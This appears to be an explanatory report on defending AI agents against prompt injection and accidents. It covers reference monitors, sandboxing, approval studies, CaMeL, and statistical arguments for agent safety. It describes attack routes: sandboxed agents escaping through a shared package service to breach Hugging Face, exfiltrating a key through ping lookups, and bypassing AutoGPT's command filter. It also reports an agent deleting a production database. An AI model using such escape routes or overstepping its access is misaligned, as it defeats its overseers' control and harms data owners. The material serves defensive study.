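Under this approach, the model can propose any tool call, but separate software checks the call against a written policy before it runs. Security engineers call this software a reference monitor. It must check every request that could affect something valuable, and the agent must have no way to change or bypass it. The user, an administrator or the developer sets the policy, so text on a web page can't give the agent new permissions.

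The researchers think more robust models help but shouldn't be the only barrier. A model may interpret the same ambiguous instruction differently from one run to the next. A rule such as "email only addresses in the hotel's contact list" gives the same result no matter how persuasive a message the agent has just read. It blocks an unknown address whether an attacker supplied it or the model misread a name.

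As evidence, the researchers trace eleven attacks on real products to neglected security principles. But writing a rule after an attack is easier than writing one beforehand that would stop the attack without blocking legitimate work.

Critics can reasonably object that tight limits make an agent much less useful. The hotel's agent could fix the booking form only by acting on information from a stranger's web page. A rule against letting web pages influence code would have blocked both a planted instruction and the repair. The researchers concede that agents often need to follow outside documentation and that conservative restrictions can prevent this.

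They also admit that nobody has a reliable way to write the policy. A phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance, but an agent's job changes with every request and sometimes partway through one. Something has to turn a request such as "fix the bug Maria describes" into exact permissions, and if a language model does it, the policy may contain the model's errors.

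### What each safeguard can do

| Safeguard | Example at the hotel | Against accidents | Against attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The coding agent can't open guests' bookings | Yes | Yes |
| Isolated environment | The agent works on a copy of the website | Yes | Yes, if it has no hidden way out |
| Allowed destinations | The agent can email only known contacts | Some, such as a mistyped address | Yes, mainly theft |
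| Spending and rate limits | The agent can spend $50 and send 20 emails a day | Limits the size of the loss | Limits the size of the loss |
| Previews | The agent lists the files a script would delete | Yes, if someone reads the list | Some, but false data can mislead the reader |
| Backups the agent cannot reach | Another account holds nightly copies | Yes, for lost data | Against destruction, not theft |
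| Delayed or reversible actions | Outgoing emails wait an hour | Yes, if someone notices in time | Yes, if someone notices in time |
| Human approval | The owner approves each refund | Some | Some |

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. It is the most general of these safeguards, because an agent can't misuse access it doesn't have. A token that covered only web domains would have saved the PocketOS database.

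The kind of action also affects how well a rule can control it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single shell command can combine many steps and carry a lot of authority, but is often easier to audit than mouse clicks. A click that looks minor may confirm a deletion. A rule can check the recipient field in an email tool, but a click provides only a position on the screen.

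An isolated environment, or sandbox, is only as secure as its connections to the outside. In July 2026 OpenAI was running agents in separate sandboxes, with some of the models' own safeguards switched off. The sandboxes shared a service for downloading software packages. The agents used it to communicate with one another and reach the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some people conclude that no sandbox will hold a sufficiently capable agent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the failure to this particular setup, because the package service could make unchecked requests to the outside. Both could be right, and the incident shows how hard it is to find every way out of a sandbox.

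A list of allowed destinations can have the same weakness. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it ran "ping", which tests whether another computer responds, without asking. Ping first looks up the other computer's name, and an attacker's hidden instructions could make the agent put a secret key into that name, so that the lookup carried the key to the attacker's server. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also notes that if a sandbox allows email, an injected prompt can still make the agent send out data in a plausible message.

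Spending and rate limits work well against errors whose harm grows with repetition. A $20 limit would have stopped Operator's $31.43 order of eggs, and a limit of ten deletions an hour would have saved most of Summer Yue's emails. They do little when a single action does the harm, such as sending one email with the guest list attached.

Some safeguards come from older engineering and have little to do with attackers. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) describes an agent that looks after a fleet of electric vehicles. Before the agent responds to an overheating battery, software checks the proposed command and simulates the result. The agent can then reduce the vehicle's power, a reversible step with a fixed limit. If a check fails, the agent does nothing and calls a person. Stopping is safe in this case, but not when an agent is halfway through changing a hotel booking.

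One developer's agent deleted his working files along with an old test environment. A trial run that counted the files first might have exposed the error before the agent deleted anything.

### Do people check what they approve?

A person can judge a case that no rule anticipated, but only if they examine the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that Claude Code asked users by default to approve every file write and shell command. Users approve 97% of its requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

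That figure alone doesn't show that people approve without looking. Most requests are probably harmless. If one in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 99.9%.

An Anthropic study tested manual approval more directly by mixing dangerous commands in with harmless ones. Testers caught only 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), according to Hyrax, a blog that summarises the study. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier, a model that screens each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was replacing manual approval with a classifier. Testers may also take less care than people working on their own files. Still, 13.6% is low enough that a company shouldn't rely on manual approval alone.

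Many users don't review requests at all. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, actions went ahead under automatic approval, which some users choose to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, including some of those 80, the request gave too little information for an informed decision. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script contains.

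*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval requests in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line. Sometimes even a detailed description of the action would not be enough, because the information a user needs may lie elsewhere in the task, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. Emailing a spreadsheet to the hotel's accountant looks harmless unless the owner knows that the agent copied guests' card numbers into it ten steps earlier.

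*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that frequent approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than trust. This is a problem for tools that treat past approvals as a guide to what the user wants.

Asking users to approve fewer, larger decisions may work better. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual requests, and infers that they read plans more carefully. They may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking the proposed design. Either way, a plan shows them how the steps fit together.

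Having a model approve actions spares people the tedium of doing it themselves. But an attacker can try to fool the reviewing model too, which is the weakness *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* tries to avoid. The 89% result came from a prepared set of commands, not from attackers who adapted to the classifier.

### Planning before reading

People would need to approve fewer actions if software could tell which ones depended on a stranger's text. CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, tracks this dependence. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL combines two older ideas. One is Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to separate the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text. The other is to label data with its origin and check the labels before using the data.

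Suppose the hotel's owner asks her agent to send the monthly report to the address in Tuesday's meeting notes. Several people can edit the notes, including an outside supplier.

1. A "privileged" model receives her request but not the notes. It writes the whole plan as a short program:

```
notes   = read_file("Tuesday meeting notes")
address = extract("address for the report", notes)
report  = read_file("Monthly report")
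send_email(address, report)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan. It opens the notes and labels their contents with where they came from and who may read them.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the notes and returns an address. The interpreter labels the address as coming from the notes.
4. Before sending the email, the interpreter gives the proposed call and its labels to a rule. The hotel's rule says that a recipient must come from the user's own request or the contact list. This address came from the notes, so the rule refuses and gives its reason.

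The supplier might have added a line to the notes telling the agent to send him the guest list as well. Even if that line completely deceives the quarantined model, the model can only return a value for "address". The plan has no step that opens the guest list, and the notes cannot add one.

CaMeL applies the rule only when the plan reaches the email, so a long task can fail at its last step. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, examines the plan before running any of it. They rank data from most to least trusted, and a value built from several sources gets the label of the least trusted one. One of their rules covers a plan very similar to the owner's, in which an agent finds Bob's address in a chat channel and sends him a message:

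AG(call_send_direct_msg → recipient_trusted)

AG means "in every state along every path", so the formula requires that whenever the plan sends a direct message, the recipient comes from a trusted source. A plan that breaks the rule goes back to the model for repair. CaMeLoT simplifies loops to keep the check manageable, so it may reject some safe plans.

### What the separation costs

The clearest measurements of the downside come from researchers who built rival systems. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, quote CaMeL's published results on the AgentDojo benchmark because they could not fully reproduce them. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on all 97 AgentDojo tasks, and *Secure-CUA* (2026) tested a version that operates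 web applications through the screen.

| Test, without attacks | Tasks completed with CaMeL | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo with GPT-4o (Bhagwatkar and colleagues) | 53.6% | 83.0% with no defence |
| AgentDojo, adapted version (*SecureClaw*) | 29.9% | 60.8% with SecureClaw |
| AgentDojo banking tasks with GPT-5.2 (Garby and colleagues) | 37.5% | 66.7% with CaMeL's rules switched off |
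| Web applications on screen (*Secure-CUA*) | 13.2% | 55.1% with no defence |

No attack succeeded in the first two tests, or in the banking test with the rules switched on. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent, which would raise the cost of a $1 task to nearly $3.

A rival's developers have little reason to tune CaMeL for its best performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports more favourably that CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with comparable task performance. Some of the loss is also avoidable. The privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any, so it needs the output's format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions omit the format, and that adding it is a modest, one-time job.

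In the banking test with the rules off, CaMeL still planned before reading, and it resisted 617 of the 622 attacks in the runs that finished. In about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attack needed an action that no sensible plan for the task would include. Turning on the rules stopped the remaining attacks but cut task completion almost in half. Planning first therefore provided most of the protection on these tasks. But AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, and an attacker who knew that the plan couldn't change would concentrate on manipulating the data.

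The rules can also reject what the user wants. In some banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and make a payment based on it, which is impossible under a rule against letting files direct payments. The strictness of the rules greatly affects how many tasks agents complete. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested two policies on AgentDojo, and both kept attack success below 1%. Agents completed 62.5% of tasks under one and 33.2% under the other, compared with 83.7% using only the benchmark's built-in defence.

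Planning everything in advance is harder on a screen, where a pop-up or a changed menu can ruin a plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the planner write alternatives for whatever might appear. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with four in AgentDojo, and kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. *Secure-CUA* instead makes a small new plan at each step, still before reading untrusted content. It completed 53.6% of tasks, almost as many as the undefended agent. The researchers were testing their own system, but the result suggests that much of the performance CaMeL loses on a screen is lost by planning the whole task at once, and that separating planning from untrusted content may itself reduce performance fairly little.

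### A false address in a permitted field

In the meeting-notes example, the rule blocked what the owner had asked for. She could relax it to accept addresses from meeting notes. But if the supplier then replaces the accountant's address with his own, the agent sends him the report. The plan still runs as written because he changed only data, as in the false-data attacks on coding agents.

A rule about who may read the report could still stop the attacker. If the report is labelled for staff and the accountant only, the interpreter can block sending it to anyone else. Someone has to maintain the list of permitted readers, and the rule wouldn't stop the report from going to the wrong member of staff.

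This is also a good place for human approval. The system could show the owner the address, its source (the notes) and who last edited the notes. She would then have to answer only one question, about a fact she can check.

Garby and colleagues found the same limit in their own system, which resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had told the agent to pay whatever a file said, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. CaMeL's designers had excluded this kind of attack from the threats they meant to stop. Foerster and colleagues found a version of it on web pages. A plan often includes a step for closing cookie notices, so an advertisement that imitated one could get the agent to click through to the attacker's site.

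Enforcement software can also have ordinary bugs. Garby and colleagues found that when CaMeL inserted an untrusted value into longer text, the result could count as trusted. Programmers can fix such a bug permanently once someone finds it, whereas a model might still fall for a reworded attack.

### Design patterns and the Rule of Two

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025), describes six ways to restrict an agent that reads untrusted text, all meant to stop that text from triggering a consequential action. In the simplest, the model only picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. In another, it chooses all its actions before reading any untrusted text. A third gives each document to a separate model that can return only a limited answer, such as yes or no. In the most flexible, the model writes a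 program in advance, as in CaMeL.

A hotel could use the simplest pattern for a form that lets guests cancel a booking or ask for a receipt. The agent would lose almost no usefulness, because the job never required it to adapt. The objection about lost usefulness is much stronger for a general assistant that should handle any email it receives.

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", from October 2025, is easier to apply because it needs no labels or special interpreter. Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrusted input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three shouldn't work without supervision, such as human approval.

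The rule would flag the meeting-notes task because the agent reads notes that outsiders can edit, opens a private report and sends email. The owner would then have to decide whether to let the agent proceed. CaMeL examines the email itself, so it could let the agent send the report to a known contact without asking her.

Limiting an agent to two properties doesn't make it harmless. An agent with no private data can still act on a false product page and order the wrong goods. The rule also does little about accidents. The PocketOS agent, which could access and change a sensitive system, deleted the database without any untrusted input.

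### What coding tools and browsers use

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 128 papers and examines six open-source agents. It finds that coding agents mostly restrict actions, while web agents mostly filter what they read and protect passwords.

Codex runs shell commands in a sandbox by default, with access to the working folder but not the network. It needs the user's approval to run a command outside the sandbox. Gemini CLI checks commands against lists of permitted and forbidden ones and requires the user's approval for the rest, but the user has to set up isolation. OpenHands has the model rate the risk of each tool call and requires the user's consent when the rating is high, but a model that an attacker has fooled might rate a harmful call as low-risk. OpenHands also assigns web browsing and file editing to separate agents.

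Claude Code also offers a sandbox. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. Since August 2026, Claude Code's individual and team plans have defaulted to auto mode, which relies on a model's judgement.

Among the web agents, Browser Use removes advertisements from pages and replaces passwords with placeholders, which it fills in only on sites the user has named. Skyvern treats one-time passwords similarly. Nanobrowser separates the part that plans from the part that navigates. Consumer products such as Atlas and Claude in Chrome have relied partly on user confirmation, and Atlas could also start a session logged out of the user's accounts.

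Kim and colleagues found large gaps:

- None of the six agents tracked where data came from, as CaMeL does.
- None of the three web agents asked people to approve important actions.
- All six kept records of their activity, but none had software that watched those records for signs of an attack.

Simple rules also failed in practice. AutoGPT, another open-source agent, checked only the first word of a command against its list of permitted commands, so a command that deleted everything could run if it followed a harmless one on the same line. Another flaw let a web page send control codes to the user's screen and change what she saw when deciding whether to approve an action. The developers' fixes reduced the damage but did not address the planted instructions that often started the attacks.

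The survey covers research up to October 2025, and the agents have changed since. But *How Agents Ask for Permission* (July 2026) found that commercial agents still depended heavily on users' approval, and that the only alternative was often a reviewing model that users had little control over.

Users can add some of the missing limits themselves. The hotel's developer could run her coding agent on a copy of the website, with a token that only works for one repository and no access to the bookings database or her mailbox. She would then have to paste Maria's description of the bug into the request, and tell Maria herself when the form worked again.

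## How much evidence would show that an agent is safe enough to act alone?

The hotel's owner is tired of approving her agent's emails and refunds. The agent has completed 1,000 tasks without a serious error, and she wonders whether it can now work alone. Her evidence is weaker than it looks, because an agent that makes a serious error in one task in 500, on average, would still have about a one in seven chance of completing 1,000 tasks without any.

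### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose the agent has the same probability p of a serious error in every task, and an error in one task doesn't affect the others. The chance of n tasks without an error is then (1 − p)^n. To find an upper limit for p, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

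p ≈ 3/n.

An agent that failed more often than this would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean record. For the hotel's 1,000 tasks, the limit is 0.3%, or about one serious error in 333 tasks.

Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

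That figure is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars' death rate were similar to that of human drivers, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths to measure it to within 20%. This would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles could be enough to test a claim about them.

An agent would have to complete about 300,000 tasks without a serious error to show that it makes fewer than one in 100,000 tasks. If it makes one, the total rises to about 474,000. At 50 tasks a day, the hotel would need more than 16 years to reach 300,000, while a developer whose agents do a million tasks a day would need about seven hours.

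On a mailing list about system safety, Derek Jones called the 400-year figure for self-driving cars "just silly", because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to justify large-scale use before it begins. Large-scale use can later show whether the decision to allow it was right, but the public bears the risk in the meantime. Waymo's cars have driven about 271 million miles without a human driver, but they were carrying passengers for much of that distance, and some of their crashes were fatal.

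A developer can run an agent on simulated tasks without putting anyone at risk, but someone still has to check the results. At two minutes per task, checking 300,000 tasks would take 10,000 hours, or about five years' work for one person. If the reviewers missed half the serious errors, the developer would need 600,000 apparently clean tasks to support the same claim.

The test tasks also have to be varied and resemble the agent's future work. Suppose a developer runs 300 tasks 1,000 times each, with no errors. If the agent always fails at certain other tasks, such as refunds in a foreign currency, these repeats won't reveal it. The developer has sampled only 300 tasks, so the upper limit on the share of tasks that always fail is 3/300, or 1%.

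### Counting what is known before testing

The 3/n rule uses only the test record, but engineers have reasons to believe that a car is safe before they put it on the road. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to take those reasons into account.

They use Bayesian inference, which starts with a degree of belief and updates it as evidence arrives. Normally, an analyst has to assign a probability to every possible failure rate. With few or no failures, the result depends heavily on that choice.

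Zhao and colleagues require less. The assessor states a probability θ that the system has met an engineering goal ε, a failure rate well below the maximum acceptable rate p. The method then considers all the beliefs that fit this statement and uses the most pessimistic. If no failures occur, the number of trials needed for 95% confidence is approximately

n ≈ ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε).

(The 19 is 0.95/0.05.) In the researchers' example, the goal is a death rate one-hundredth that of human drivers. The table gives their figures for cars, and figures calculated the same way for an agent that must make fewer than one serious error in 100,000 tasks, where the goal is one in ten million.

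| What the assessor believes before testing | Car: miles without a death | Agent: tasks without a serious error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the 3/n rule) | 275 million | 300,000 |
| 90% sure that it meets the goal | 69 million | 75,000 |
| 10% sure that it meets the goal | 476 million | 520,000 |

Strong prior confidence cuts the amount of testing by three-quarters, but only if it is justified. By this formula, an assessor who starts out 95% sure needs no testing. Strigini, one of the researchers, says that how confident people can be after a period of safe operation depends heavily on how confident they can be before it.

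Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on simulations, the track record of similar systems and checks of simple safety equipment. A subsystem that only brings a car to a safe stop might not need machine learning, so engineers could verify it with conventional methods.

The closest equivalent for an agent is software that checks each tool call against a fixed rule. If the hotel's refund tool rejects any amount above $50, the owner has good reason to believe larger refunds will be extremely rare before the agent has issued a single refund. She has no comparable reason to believe the agent will always understand an angry guest's email.

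The method requires much more evidence when failures occur. If there have been 43 deaths, supporting a claim of 20% fewer deaths than human drivers takes about 5 billion miles by the classical calculation, but 79 billion by the conservative Bayesian one.

### What happens when the agent changes?

All these figures assume that the system and its surroundings stay the same, which Strigini says is normally untrue. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much more testing a new version would need after the old one had driven 69 million miles without a death:

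- If the assessor is certain that the new version is no more dangerous, it needs no further testing.
- If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million more miles.
- If the assessor is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million more.

So the new version can need more testing than the old one did, because the assessor had strong reasons to think that the old version met its goal but thinks only that the new one is probably no worse. The agent in the table would need about 21,000 more test tasks if the assessor were 99% confident that the new version is no worse, and about 190,000 more if the assessor were 80% confident.

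The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city. Giving an agent a new tool is similar, because the agent can then do harm that it couldn't have done in earlier trials. If the agent couldn't send email during its first 300,000 tasks, those tasks provide no evidence about whether it would email the wrong person.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) reviews how engineers can apply established reliability methods to AI. It advises documenting every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and retesting whatever the change affects, because the old evidence may no longer hold. With ordinary software, engineers can often work out which parts a change affects. But retraining a model can change its behaviour on any task, so the developer may have to repeat most of the tests.

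### Why trial counts fail against attackers

The 3/n rule gives an upper bound on an agent's failure rate for tasks like those in the test, but an attacker can choose a different kind of task. A test on 300,000 real emails would probably miss a harmful wording that appears in one email in ten million, and an attacker who discovers that wording can send it every day.

Attackers also learn from their failures and can reuse a successful attack against every copy of the agent. The number of attacks may rise after the test, because a widely used agent is a more valuable target.

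A test against attackers therefore measures an agent's resistance only to those attackers. In Anthropic's browser test of Claude Opus 5 with its strongest safeguards, none of 1,290 attempts in 129 scenarios succeeded. Attempts at the same scenario are not independent, and counting each scenario once gives an upper limit of 2.3% under the 3/n rule. If all the attempts were independent, the limit would be 0.23% per attempt. A more skilled attacker could do better, as government red teamers did against an earlier Claude model.

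Anyone who publishes a red-team result should therefore state how many attackers took part, how long they had, how many attempts they made, how much computing power they used and what they knew about the defences. The hotel's owner could then compare this effort with the effort a thief might make to get her guest list. If 20 specialists who know the safeguards fail to extract the list in 500 hours, a casual thief will probably fail too. But she still wouldn't know the probability of a successful attack next year.

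### Testing the dangerous cases on purpose

A developer can learn more about accidental failures from each trial by testing the agent in conditions likely to cause them. Pan and colleagues call this accelerated testing. It can mean running more tasks, giving the agent faulty or misleading inputs, or making its surroundings less reliable, for example by breaking its tools. Deliberately causing such faults is called fault injection.

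Suppose the hotel's booking system times out during one task in 1,000. The developer runs 300 test tasks, causes a timeout in each, and finds no serious errors. By the 3/n rule, the agent makes a serious error in at most 1% of tasks with a timeout. Timeouts therefore cause serious errors in at most one in 100,000 of all tasks. The developer would have had to run about 300,000 ordinary tasks to encounter 300 timeouts by chance.

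This calculation needs a good estimate of how often timeouts occur in real use, and it covers only one hazard. Ten hazards with the same limit could together cause one serious error in 10,000 tasks, and no developer can list every hazard.

Scenario tests apply the same approach to whole situations, such as a guest cancelling a room while the agent is moving the booking to another date. A simulation lets the agent make mistakes without real consequences, but it must behave like the real booking system. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers injected faults into agents' web connections. Reliability depended on both the model and the software around it, so a developer should test the complete agent.

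They also describe a simulation of a self-driving car in which errors in one part of the perception system made errors in other parts more likely. Statistical models that treated the parts as independent did worse. The same problem can arise when one agent checks another. If an agent makes an error in one task in 1,000 and its checker misses one error in 1,000, multiplying the two gives one undetected error in a million tasks. If both run on the same model and misread the same email, the actual rate could be far higher.

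### Giving an agent more freedom in stages

Pan and colleagues recommend limiting early use to tasks that a person confirms, and restricting irreversible actions until the controls have been shown to work in real use. The hotel's agent might at first only draft replies. After 3,000 drafts without a serious error, the upper limit on its serious error rate would be one in 1,000, and the owner could let it send routine replies after an hour's delay. Later, she could let it issue small refunds. One hotel would take too long to collect 300,000 tasks without a serious error, so for the final stages she would need evidence from the developer's other customers.

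The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is using a similar approach for Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox. In July 2026 it exempted Zoox from parts of eight vehicle safety standards. According to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026), the exemption lets NHTSA issue operating authorisations that may expand as the technology matures.

Fewer human corrections aren't enough to justify the next stage. Test drivers of automated cars record a "disengagement" each time control passes from the car to the driver. Zhao and colleagues argue against basing safety decisions directly on the trend in disengagements, and Pan and colleagues point out that such counts miss dangerous behaviour when nobody takes over. The hotel's owner would also make fewer corrections if she stopped reading the drafts carefully.

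### Putting the evidence into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Pan and colleagues recommend writing a similar document, which they call a reliability case, before giving an AI system more autonomy. The table uses their headings for a hypothetical reliability case for the hotel's agent.

| Part of the case | Example for the hotel |
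|---|---|
| Intended function | Answer booking emails and issue refunds of up to $50 |
| Operating conditions | The hotel's own mailbox and booking system, with a named model and set of tools |
| Definition of failure | The agent pays the wrong person or sends a guest's data to someone else |
| Metrics | Serious errors per 100,000 tasks, with an upper limit |
| Tests | Ordinary tasks, injected faults, and attacks with a stated budget |
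| Monitoring | Staff check a random sample of tasks each week |
| Limits and updates | The case doesn't cover group bookings, and a new model or tool requires new tests |

The argument can combine different kinds of evidence. Trial counts can support a claim about misread dates, while the $50 limit in the refund software supports a claim about large losses, whether an attacker or an ordinary mistake causes them. The developer usually writes the argument and has an interest in a favourable conclusion, so an independent reviewer should check it.

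Safety cases may become compulsory for driverless trucks in the United States. A bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, would direct the Department of Transportation to develop a standard requiring manufacturers to show, through a safety case, that their trucks are at least as safe as human-driven vehicles. A House committee approved it by 62 votes to 2 in May 2026, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026). Despite the article's title, this was not a vote of the full House.

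### Who has to report a failure?

Since 2021 NHTSA has required certain manufacturers and operators to report crashes of automated vehicles. The duty applies if the automated system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. The current rules took effect in June 2025, and NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* set out two deadlines for vehicles with automated driving systems, such as robotaxis:

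- **Five days** after the company learns of a crash, if someone died or went to hospital, the crash involved a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user being hit, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle needed towing.
- **The 15th of the following month** for other crashes with property damage, if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle hit something.

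The previous rules allowed only one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA extended the deadline partly because its own follow-up often began several days later.

These reports help NHTSA find defects, but they don't provide a crash rate. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far they drive them. Companies that collect more data from their cars may also report more crashes.

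A robotaxi operator has five days to report a serious crash, but the order does not apply to office or coding agents. The public learned of the accidents at PocketOS and Replit because the customers posted about them. In the Medicare case, OpenAI notified the Australian agency 29 days after its own security team documented the breach.

A similar duty for agents could cover deleted production data, leaked personal data and unauthorised payments above a set amount. But developers can't report accidents they don't know about. NHTSA has this problem with driver-assistance systems in private cars, because the manufacturer may hear of a crash only if the owner gets in touch. The developers of an open-source agent running on a customer's own computer would have the same problem.

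### Standards for cars and agents

The United States does not yet have performance standards for automated driving. NHTSA plans to develop tests of "behavioral competencies" and hopes to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends, according to Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*. In June 2026 the agency withdrew a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles, as Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports.

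In 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a risk management framework for AI in general. It divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. CAISI, the NIST centre that tested whether attackers could hijack agents, has published advice on how to run such tests.

In 2026 NIST released a draft evaluation method, TEVV-Athlon. Pan and colleagues describe its four stages as setting objectives, designing evaluations for the context, taking measurements and examining the evidence. They consider both NIST documents useful guides to the process, but say that a claim about an agent's reliability still needs measurements from the exact configuration in use. Even if the hotel's owner followed the process, she would still have to decide whether one serious error in 100,000 tasks is acceptable.

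### What data would give an error rate?

To calculate serious errors per task, a developer needs to count both the errors and the tasks. Pan and colleagues use California's disengagement reports to show why the amount of use matters. Between December 2017 and November 2019, Waymo had 224 disengagements and Zoox had 58. But Waymo had 0.083 disengagements per 1,000 miles, while Zoox had 0.593, about seven times as many.

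They say that agents still lack a public collection of field data that links failures to the amount of use. Existing registries of agent incidents help people find similar cases, but can't provide a rate. A useful collection would include:

- the number of tasks, hours of work and tool calls, including those without any error;
- each serious error, under a definition and severity scale chosen in advance;
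- the model version, tools, permissions and stored memory at the time;
- whether a person approved the action, and whether anyone reversed the harm.

Companies could remove the contents of emails and files from these records, as long as investigators could still reconstruct what the agent did.

The developer would also need to look for errors that nobody reported. Suppose reviewers check a random sample of 30,000 tasks and find three serious errors, only one of which a user had reported. The estimated rate is one in 10,000, and users seem to report about a third of the errors. Both estimates are very uncertain because they are based on only three errors, but the sample shows that counting only user reports would make the agent look safer than it is.

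Errors can also cluster, for example after a faulty update, which makes a trend harder to establish. Waymo's disengagements per mile appeared to fall by about 2% a month, but when Pan and colleagues allowed for the extra variation in the monthly counts, they could not distinguish the fall from no change. They recommended continued monitoring instead of a claim of progress.

Successful attacks need a separate count, along with the number of attacks the agents encountered. Without the second number, a year with no successful attacks could mean either that the defences worked or that nobody attacked.
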